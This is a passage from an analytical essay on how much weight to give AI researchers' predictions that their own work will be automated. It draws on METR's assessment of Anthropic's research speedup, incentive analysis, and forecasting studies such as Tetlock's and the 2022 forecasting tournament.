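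Because of the removals, readers have to rely on METR's testimony, but METR was in a good position to know. It was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to mark where the missing evidence mattered. As Mowshowitz notes, its team had not expected a large acceleration, so it was not simply confirming a view it already held. However, METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together, so publishing everything would probably not have settled the matter.

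Even Anthropic's official figures were vaguer than they sounded. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speedup from AI that less than doubled the pace of its research. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 but thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

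### How people can feel twelve times faster at a company that is twice as fast

Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, where they voted with emoji, their average estimate was that they worked about 12 times faster with Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

A few very high answers could account for most of the average in such a poll. If nine employees say 3 times and one says 93 times, the average is 12. Even if every employee had become 12 times faster at the tasks they had in mind, the company could still be only about twice as fast, because other parts of the work would take as long as before.

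The formula used earlier for work that AI does instantly needs one more term. Let *s* be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and let *k* be how many times faster that share becomes:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

If AI makes half of the work on a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 54, because the half that AI speeds up shrinks from 50 days to about four and the other half still takes 50. Those 50 days might be spent waiting for a training run to finish or working out what a confusing result means.

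The formula also shows why METR's estimate can't confirm the polls. If AI had made the same half of the work only four times faster, the work as a whole would go 1.6 times faster. If it had made that half 30 times faster, the overall speedup would be 1.94. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers all of these, so employees could be exaggerating threefold and it would be hard to tell from the company's measured progress.

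### Estimating output from the amount of code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked how much more research each person must be producing if that is true.

His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that research depends on both code and everything else they do:

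research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. Because the exponent is 0.5, extra code helps less and less when thinking and planning don't increase with it.

Kwa then checked whether the answer depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend the time they save on other work and only about 17% of their time on code. For them to merge eight times as much code in that time, AI would have to make them about 23 times faster at coding, and their output would rise by a factor of about 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they would spend about 83% of their time on it. AI would then need to make them only about five times faster at coding, and their output would rise by a factor of 2.9. The differences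 in coding time and speed nearly cancel, so the output estimate depends little on how well code substitutes for other work.

The assumptions about the code matter more. If AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, Kwa's estimate is 2.3 to 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines for the same job, as it seems to have done in the 2025 trial. His rough correction for that lowers the range to 1.8 to 2.1 times. His overall estimate, which counts only AI's help with code, is about 2.5 times.

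Kwa says at the start that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. He is unsure how much of their time researchers used to spend on code, and uses one half for simplicity. His simplest model gives a factor of 1.9 if the share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. He also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but they may be writing more code just because AI has made it more fun.

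Kwa's work shows a flaw in the simple example of a project with a fixed half. If every piece of research needed the same amount of code as before, a company that did 1.85 times as much research would also merge 1.85 times as much code, but Anthropic merged eight times as much. Some of the difference may be longer or less useful code, but some comes from work that people would once have skipped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Those extra experiments have some value, though probably less on average than the ones researchers would have run anyway.

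### Whether twelvefold is too high

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, researchers would have to be working about 3.5 times faster, under a rule that Ryan Greenblatt, who scored Dario Amodei's forecast about code, has suggested and Kwa also uses. The rule is that the pace of research rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, because computing power matters nearly as much as people do. If researchers were 12 times faster, the pace would be almost four times the old one, which is above METR's range. The polls would then be much too high.

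Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the poll figure may be about right. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, researchers have to be faster by the square of that figure, or four to nine times as fast. Faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work over time. Cotra estimates that researchers have to be about ten times as fast for the overall pace to double, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

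| Assumption | Researcher speedup needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Half of the work never gets faster | No speedup is enough |
| Greenblatt's rule | About 3.5 times |
| Cotra's estimate | About 10 times |

If half of the work never gets faster, AI's contribution has almost reached its limit, and the people who do that half are safe for now. But on Greenblatt's or Cotra's view, further gains in researchers' speed would keep raising the pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That counts against a fixed limit, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence is.

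The match between Cotra's ten and the polls' twelve doesn't prove that employees judge their speed well. Slightly different assumptions would have changed Cotra's ten to four or twenty, so researchers could have found a model to match a poll with either answer.

### What self-reports can support

Self-reports are better evidence of the direction of AI's effect than of its size. In 2026, employees' answers, programmers' refusal to work by hand, the rise in merged code and METR's measurements at Anthropic are all evidence that AI makes research faster. This agreement matters because self-reports alone were wrong even about the direction in early 2025. An insider who says that AI now helps a great deal is probably right, but nobody should use "twelve times" as a measurement in a calculation.

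Researchers' estimates can also show change over time, if the researchers keep making the same kind of error. Someone whose true speedup rises from 1.2 to 2.4, and who always overstates it by 50%, will report 1.8 and then 3.6, which correctly shows a doubling even though both figures are too high. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027.

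That is weaker than a true series, because respondents gave all three answers in one sitting. People who feel that AI has improved may underestimate how much it helped them in the past. Or they may still overestimate it, since AI was slowing down the programmers in METR's trial during a period that included March 2025. The trial involved different people and measured their time rather than the value of their work, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

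Anthropic's own figures rose faster. Its staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, according to Kwa, and the Slack polls averaged a twelvefold gain in October. The benefit very likely grew, but these figures don't show that it tripled, because one is a median and the other an average, and the polls may have asked different things.

Even an accurate report of growing speed would not give a date for redundancy. If the felt speedup tripled again, from 12 to 36 times, on the same half of the work, the work as a whole would go only 1.95 times as fast as without AI, instead of 1.85. Researchers become redundant when AI takes over the other half, and their speed on the first half is weak evidence of when that will happen. Anthropic's rough estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is more direct evidence.

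## Correcting for motives and for who is asked

A researcher who judges AI's progress well may still give the public a date that is too early or too late, because the answer can bring money, attention or comfort. Almost everyone who works in AI has some such motive, so pointing one out proves little. Working out what people with a given motive would predict, and then checking whether they do predict it, is more useful.

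### Motives for giving early dates

Employees of AI companies often own shares, which gain value when investors expect the company to automate a lot of work. If shares drive their predictions, employees who own many should predict earlier dates for automation than colleagues who own few, and should sound bolder in public than in private. Testing the first pattern would require data on employees' shareholdings. There is a little evidence against the second. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers may sound more measured in public and express greater fear in private, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. However, this is one person's impression, and it is about how dangerous AI is rather than when it will automate work.

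Owning shares can also give people a reason to play down AI's dangers. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that Coxon blamed light US regulation partly on two of President Trump's advisers, David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and accused them of saying only things "that benefit their stock price". If a listener attributes both alarming and reassuring statements to the speakers' shares, that explanation can't show which statements to discount.

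If fundraising drives predictions, companies should make their boldest forecasts when they are seeking investors, and leaders should be bolder than their employees. The timing fits. Jerry Tworek's startup was seeking money when he gave his interview, and Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. However, AI companies need money almost all the time. A startup founder told Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, that they have to raise "another $20 billion every year". Their forecasts would coincide with fundraising even if it had no influence on them. The gap between leaders and employees is better evidence, and it appeared in at least one case. Dario Amodei's claim about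 AI-written code at Anthropic was bolder than what Ryan Greenblatt pieced together, partly from conversations with employees.

Companies that want to hire talented people have a reason to tell them that the important work is happening now and will soon be over. Coxon said nearly this to Stanford students in November. He told them that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself, and "after that, it's all politics". But he had left the industry and was campaigning to slow it down, so he wasn't recruiting for anyone. Telling people a job will end in a year is also an odd way to recruit them, unless the pay or the sense of taking part in history makes up for it.

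That sense of history may be a motive too. People who want their work to matter might place the turning point within their own careers, attach enormous stakes to it, and keep saying so even when they have nothing to sell. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees something like this at the leading companies. He says in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the step from anxiety about AI agents to fear of human extinction "feels very religious", and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. This motive is the hardest to test, because well-informed people would talk the same way if the turning point were close.

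### Motives for giving late dates

Pride in a skill would lead people to expect AI to take over other work before their own. AI researchers did this to some extent in the 2023 survey. In a more recent podcast that Lambert summarizes, Charlie O'Neill, one of three technical guests, expected AI to manage a month of ordinary white-collar work within one or two years, but thought a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity would take five to ten. O'Neill's reason was that researchers would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. Another guest, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, expected the same gain in about two years. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 15 of 25 participants made a similar distinction between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Researchers probably take most pride in their ideas,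 but today's agents also seem to be worse at ideas than at carrying them out, so either pride or good judgment could explain these answers.

If company employees feared regulation, they would play down automation in front of politicians and talk about it more freely among themselves. Coxon's account of calmer public statements fits that pattern, but the July statement to the US government, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, does not. Coxon's cynical explanation is that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave. If he is right, the endorsements are better evidence of what employees believe than of what their leaders believe.

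People who dislike the idea of losing their work might avoid the subject or give vague, distant dates. But some researchers raised the loss of jobs or relevance themselves, in six of the 25 interviews. A professor from China said "You become irrelevant" about a future in which AI improves itself.

Academics also have a more immediate reason to sound skeptical. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises such scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said academics worry about losing funding. But the academics were still skeptical in these anonymous interviews, which suggests that fear of ridicule or lost funding doesn't fully explain their skepticism.

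### Expecting automation for everyone else

In 2016, 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of today's human work within 50 years, according to a survey of about 2,000 adults described in Los Angeles Times' *Americans think robots will steal jobs, but not theirs* (2016). But most workers made an exception for themselves. Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*, the report on that survey, gives their answers when asked whether their own job would still exist in its current form in 50 years:

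| Will your job exist in its current form in 50 years? | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Definitely | 36% |
| Probably | 44% |
| Probably not | 12% |
| Definitely not | 6% |

Only 11% of the workers were even somewhat concerned about losing their current job to a machine. Any one of them could be right to expect their own job to survive, but 80% of them can hardly all be right if machines take over much of the work people do. Manual workers were more likely than managers and executives to say their job would "definitely" last (41% compared with 23%).

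An AI researcher who says "AI will do my job too" has not made the common exception for their own job. That is a reason to give the prediction more weight than a forecast about strangers' jobs, but how much more depends on how unusual such predictions are where the researcher works. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of workers whose jobs will disappear say beforehand that AI will do their jobs, and 10% of workers whose jobs will survive say the same. The likelihood ratio is 3, so hearing a worker say this would raise the estimated chance that their job will disappear from 20% to 43%. If the figures at an AI company are instead 90% and 75%, the ratio is 1.2, and the estimate would rise from 20% to only 23%.

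AI companies probably resemble the second case more. Tworek described researchers telling one another that these were their last few days of work. When all their colleagues say this, researchers no longer have to overcome the usual reluctance to predict their own redundancy.

### When a statement costs the speaker something

US law has a rule based on the idea that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception for a "statement against interest" when the speaker is unavailable to testify. It covers a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial or property interests, or so likely to expose the speaker to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be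 true". Criminal cases can also require corroborating evidence.

A researcher who owns shares in his employer may profit from his own redundancy, even though predicting it sounds like a statement against his interest. Suppose a researcher, Ben, earns $500,000 a year and owns $5 million of shares in his employer. If the company automates his job and its shares rise by half, he loses his salary but gains $2.5 million, or five years' pay. He may still prefer to keep working, but he has no clear financial interest in denying that automation is coming.

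Ben's statement would fail the test even if he owned no shares, because the rule concerns harm caused by *making* the statement. Someone who admits to owing money may have to pay because of the admission. Telling a journalist that AI will take his job won't cause Ben to lose it. He would risk more by telling investors that his company's models are useless for research, so that admission would deserve more belief.

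People often mix admissions that harm their own interests with claims that don't. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a mixture in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted that he knew about the drugs but said they belonged to Williamson. Justice O'Connor wrote that the admission did not make the rest of Harris's story more credible, since mixing falsehood with truth is "one of the most effective ways to lie". Blaming someone more important might have earned Harris a shorter sentence. The Court sent the case back so that lower courts could examine each remark separately.

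Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) at Anthropic, published a mixed statement of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as writing that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission could embarrass a company about to sell shares, so readers have more reason to believe it. In the same post he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, which implies that extremely powerful AI may arrive by then. The Associated Press reports that skeptics think such warnings help make the companies' products seem all-powerful. By the Court's reasoning, readers should not believe the part about powerful AI more readily just because Hubinger also made an admission that could embarrass Anthropic.

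Some academics are more plausibly speaking against their own interest than Ben is. New Jersey courts apply a version of the rule that also counts harm to a person's "social interest". A professor who loses colleagues' respect for predicting the automation of AI research has suffered that kind of harm, while the same prediction might make a company researcher more popular at work.

Even a statement against the speaker's own interests is mainly evidence of honesty. The Supreme Court lists dangers in hearsay besides lying, including that the speaker misperceived events or remembers them badly. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrongly said AI had saved them time, though they had no obvious reason to lie.

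### In public, in confidence and on leaving

Another way to test motives is to compare what people say in settings where they have different things to gain.

| Setting | Motives that weaken | Motives that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interview | None | Shares, fundraising, recruiting, attention |
| Anonymous interview | The wish to impress investors, employers or the public | Pride, a sense of importance, loyalty to a group's beliefs |
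| Statement on leaving | Fear of the employer, and sometimes shares | Justifying the decision, winning support for a cause, attention |

In anonymous interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research. If early dates were mostly sales talk, we would expect researchers to sound much less confident when speaking anonymously. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories of the July statement withheld their names, so they weren't seeking publicity for themselves. Both findings count against the idea that insiders predict this only to sell something. They are weaker evidence about how much insiders exaggerate, because nobody has compared the same people's public and anonymous answers, and the interviewers knew who the participants were.

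Coxon's resignation is the best-known recent case of an insider speaking publicly while leaving. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first long stage of building a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he would have received his first shares after six months, and he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

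He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he was attacking it too. Someone trying to profit from the two companies' valuations would be unlikely to give up shares in one and publicly criticize both. His resignation is therefore strong evidence that he believes what he says about the danger.

It is weaker evidence about when researchers will become redundant. The resignation post was about danger and the race between companies, and the remark about students having a year left came two months later. By then Coxon was campaigning for a cap on the share of computing power used to train AI, and people are more likely to support a cap if they think time is short. After the Stanford event he said that people "need to start publicly freaking out more". Someone who wants that has a reason to choose a date from the early end of an uncertain range, even if they are sincere.

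A single resignation also can't show what researchers in general believe. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists earlier departures that drew attention to AI's risks, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023, Jan Leike's and Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Researchers who quit because progress seems slow have less reason to write a dramatic post, and few journalists would cover it if they did. The public therefore hears from an unrepresentative group of departing researchers, whose statements don't show how many others left unimpressed.

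The size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar one by Leike. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against new data centers between the two posts. Lichtenberg's article also describes availability cascades, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

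Agreement from people who stayed is more informative. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct here", and two other safety researchers at Anthropic backed the account. All three still worked there, so the belief that AI could be catastrophic isn't confined to people who have to justify resigning. But they agreed only about the danger, because Coxon had not yet said that researchers had a year left.

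A calculation with invented figures shows how much a listener can gain by ruling out a motive. Suppose AI research really will be automated by some year, and 60% of insiders sincerely expect it. If it won't be, 40% of insiders expect it anyway. Now compare two speakers who both predict it:

- **Someone who has proved their sincerity:** the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which raises a 20% estimate to 27%.
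- **Someone from a group in which half would say it whatever they believed:** the probabilities of hearing it become 80% and 70%, so the ratio is about 1.14 and the estimate rises to 22%.

Evidence of sincerity raises the estimate, but no sacrifice could raise it above 27% in this example, because 40% of insiders would be sincerely wrong. That share could be high if AI companies attract people who already expected fast progress.

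### Who joins, who stays and who answers

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect machines to take over AI research within five years. Of these believers, 30% join a leading AI company because they think the world's most important work is happening there, while only 5% of the other 800 join. The companies then employ 60 believers and 40 doubters, so 60% of their researchers expect automation soon, compared with 140 of the 900 outside, or about 16%. A journalist who polled both groups would find a gap of about 44 percentage points, even though no one had learned anything from working at a company.

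Departures could widen or narrow this gap. Doubters may tire of colleagues who talk constantly about the end of their profession and leave, but Coxon left because he took the prospect so seriously.

Field and colleagues' interviews are a useful source on this gap, but they can't show how common each view is. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 (about 14%) agreed to take part in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 came from searches for papers using phrases such as "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. Eight came from conference workshops on related subjects, including self-improving models. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from other participants, whom the interviewers had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. This is a sensible way to collect different arguments, but people who had never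 given the subject much thought were unlikely to be invited.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Among everyone invited, the share who hold that view could be anywhere from 11%, if all those who did not take part disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed. Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random and do not claim a consensus among researchers.

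The participants included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Most of the current company researchers thought that steady improvements would lead to automated AI research. The academics were more divided. Several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, but one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Former company researchers had mixed views.

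The groups are so small that moving two or three people to another category would change the results. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude helped sort the answers for the charts. Field and colleagues did not measure whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way.

### Better information or self-selection

Participants' comments support both explanations of the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside had seen for themselves how fast AI was improving and how earlier objections "turned out to be false". Others at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them.

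People may also change their minds after joining a company without learning anything new about AI. Company participants described frequent discussions of self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged. One professor said of academia that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A new employee could absorb the company's view the way a new PhD student learns to be skeptical.

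Lambert considers whether employees have become more worried because of unpublished breakthroughs or because they work in an anxious culture and now see thousands of agents at work. He leans toward the second explanation, with a lot of uncertainty. He also quotes a prediction by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, that people who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years will prove "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". Ngo expects very fast progress but no superintelligence within eight years. If he is right, insiders do know something about the direction of AI, but their dates are too early.

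The best way to separate the explanations would be to ask researchers for their predicted dates when they apply for a job and again a year after they start. If self-selection explains the divide, the applicants who are hired should already give early dates when they apply. If their dates move only after they join, either information or company culture could be responsible. Comparing employees who use the newest internal models with colleagues in the same office who don't would help distinguish the two. Company takeovers offer another test, because the acquired firm's staff may gain access to inside information without having chosen to work for the buyer.

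Another useful check would be to show inside evidence to outsiders and see whether they change their minds. Something close to this happened in November 2026, when METR reported on its nearly three months inside Anthropic. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, but most members concluded that there probably was one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their predicted dates in response, though it also covers the many skeptics.

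The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was one of those who changed their predictions. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He cites METR's findings and had not chosen to work at an AI company, which favors the information explanation. But he says his views changed over three months, and METR's report had been out for only eight days. He also credits debates with other people and AI's progress on problems whose answers are easy to check. And because he regularly interviews AI researchers, he hears much the same talk as their colleagues do.

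METR's evaluators are the better test, and their change of mind suggests that inside information explains at least part of why insiders think progress has sped up. It probably explains less of their confidence about dates, because employees can see how an unreleased model performs today but have to guess, as outsiders do, how soon the remaining obstacles will be overcome. Self-selection is therefore a greater concern when an insider predicts a year than when the same person describes what a model can already do.

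## Comparing insiders with other forecasters

Anthropic's researchers know better than outsiders what the company's unreleased models can do now, but that doesn't necessarily make them the best at predicting what models will do in 2035. How much to rely on AI researchers' predictions of their own redundancy depends partly on how well skill at building AI carries over to predicting its progress, and on whether anyone else predicts it better.

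### When experience makes a hunch reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied how experts go wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed. An expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough that the same signs tend to come before the same outcomes, and if the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

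Experienced nurses on wards for premature babies can sometimes sense an infection before a blood test shows it. Infected babies show similar signs, and the nurse soon learns from the test whether she was right. People who pick individual stocks also get plenty of feedback, but the signs they rely on have little stable connection with later prices.

An AI researcher's hunch about next month's experiment meets both conditions fairly well. Suppose a researcher tests two changes to a training method every week. Similar changes tend to have similar effects on models of similar size, and she sees a score within days. After five years she has seen about 500 results, so her feeling that a change won't work is strong evidence that it won't.

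Her forecast for the next decade meets neither condition. Computing power, investment, methods and laws are changing at once, so no earlier decade is a close guide to the next one. Feedback is also slow. If she made a ten-year forecast every January from the age of 25, she would have only eleven results by 45, from overlapping periods.

An AI researcher who predicts that she will be redundant in two years has experience that helps with only part of that prediction. She has seen several generations of models arrive and may be working on the next one, so she has some practice at guessing what it will be able to do. But no AI researcher has yet seen the whole profession automated, so none has learned which signs come shortly before that happens.

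Kahneman and Klein warned that experts can feel just as confident when these conditions aren't met. Many professionals are skilled at some parts of their work but not others, and don't notice where their skill ends. A researcher who has correctly predicted the results of experiments all year may feel equally sure when forecasting automation in 2030.

These conditions apply to intuition. If a researcher calculates a date from published data on how fast models improve, readers can check the data and the method instead of trusting a hunch. So it helps to ask anyone who says "two years" how they arrived at that figure.

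### What Tetlock found

Political experts' forecasts have been tested over a much longer period than AI researchers' have. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on tens of thousands of forecasts he collected over nearly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, the experts did hardly better than if they had assigned every listed outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did about as well as informed people forecasting outside their own specialty.

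Experts who explained most events with one big idea made less accurate forecasts than those who drew on many, and they did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty. The experts most in demand with journalists also tended to be less accurate. An AI researcher who expects more computing power to solve every remaining problem, and who often appears on television, fits both descriptions.

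Tetlock's findings may not fully apply to AI, because AI has steadier trends than politics and because his experts weren't building what they were predicting. But the findings are a reason not to assume that the person who knows most about a subject will forecast it best.

Tetlock later co-led a team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. The most accurate 2% of the team's forecasters each year became known as superforecasters, and as a group they stayed accurate in later years. Most of the questions closed within about a year, so superforecasters have had the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein required, but they have had no more practice than anyone else at forecasting the 2040s.

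### The planning fallacy

Builders who predict when their own project will be finished are also prone to the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in the thesis they were finishing. The students also predicted the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as badly as it could.

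| Students' estimate | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

The average thesis took 64% longer than the student's best guess and a week longer than the student's worst-case estimate. Only about 30% of students finished by the date they had predicted.

Other experiments in the series suggested why students were too optimistic. When they thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how the work ahead would go and rarely mentioned how earlier work had gone. They put past delays down to one-off causes, such as a broken computer, that they didn't expect to happen again. When the researchers had students connect their past experience with the task ahead, the optimism disappeared.

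The students doing the work expected to finish earlier than they did. Students who predicted when somebody else would finish paid more attention to past delays, and on average they overestimated how long the other person would take.

AI forecasts show a similar pattern. Dario Amodei predicted how much code AI would write, a change his own company was trying to bring about, and his date was too early. Researchers answering surveys mostly predict what other people will build, and their recent dates for mathematics and code have been too late. The parallel is only suggestive, because a thesis is a known task that students finish every year, whereas nobody knows all the steps that remain before AI research can run without people. If the pattern holds, insiders will tend to predict dates that are too early for their own projects, but outsiders may also be wrong.

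### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who can't follow a technical argument can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

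A layperson can learn something from a debate between an insider and a critic without understanding all of it. If the insider says that AI will replace researchers in two years, and the critic replies that AI still chooses experiments badly, the layperson can notice whether the insider answers the objection or just repeats the date. This is weak evidence, because a quick talker can win a debate while being wrong.

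Other people's agreement with an expert counts as evidence only to the extent that they would have noticed if the expert was mistaken. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers add no support to the guru's opinion, because they would agree whether he was right or wrong. This is a problem for counting agreement among insiders who work in the same few buildings and read the same internal messages.

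Degrees, prizes and senior posts are evidence that qualified people respect a researcher, but mostly for building AI rather than for forecasting. A researcher's stake in the outcome matters too, though nearly everyone in this debate has one.

Goldman thought experts' past records might be the best evidence a layperson can get. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check how an astronomer calculated the date of an eclipse, but can look up on the day and see whether it happens. A few AI forecasts have now reached their predicted dates, so laypeople can check them in the same way.

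### The tournament of 2022

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a four-stage, four-month tournament, described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their answers on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

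By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

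| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists were closer on all four. On the Olympiad, they gave gold, the actual outcome, a 1-in-12 chance, nearly four times the superforecasters' 1 in 43. Yet someone who trusted the specialists would have been almost as surprised by the result as someone who trusted the superforecasters. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the specialists scored 0.84 on that question and the superforecasters 0.95, while a forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

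Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise probably decided all four questions, so counting the results as four separate wins would be a mistake.

The climate questions in the same tournament suggest another reason for caution. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe something to a habit of expecting progress in their own field.

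Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields had nearly the same accuracy. Individual members of either group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, much as Tetlock had found. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one type of forecaster. The improvement was about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five out of six of the others.

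The tournament also tested whether good short-range forecasters agree about the distant future. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Accuracy on the questions that have closed had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. A good record over three years is therefore little help in choosing between forecasts for 2050, though it may help more with a forecast for 2028.

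The published scores don't separate people at leading AI companies from other specialists, so they can't show whether insiders would have done better still.

### Steinhardt's contest

In an earlier contest, generalists also underestimated AI, but a specialist did worse. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MATH, which he had helped create. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the MATH problems. Experienced forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the best score in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

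The forecasters' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, a gain of about six percentage points in the first year. At the end of that month Google announced a model called Minerva, which scored 50.3%, a gain of more than 43 points.

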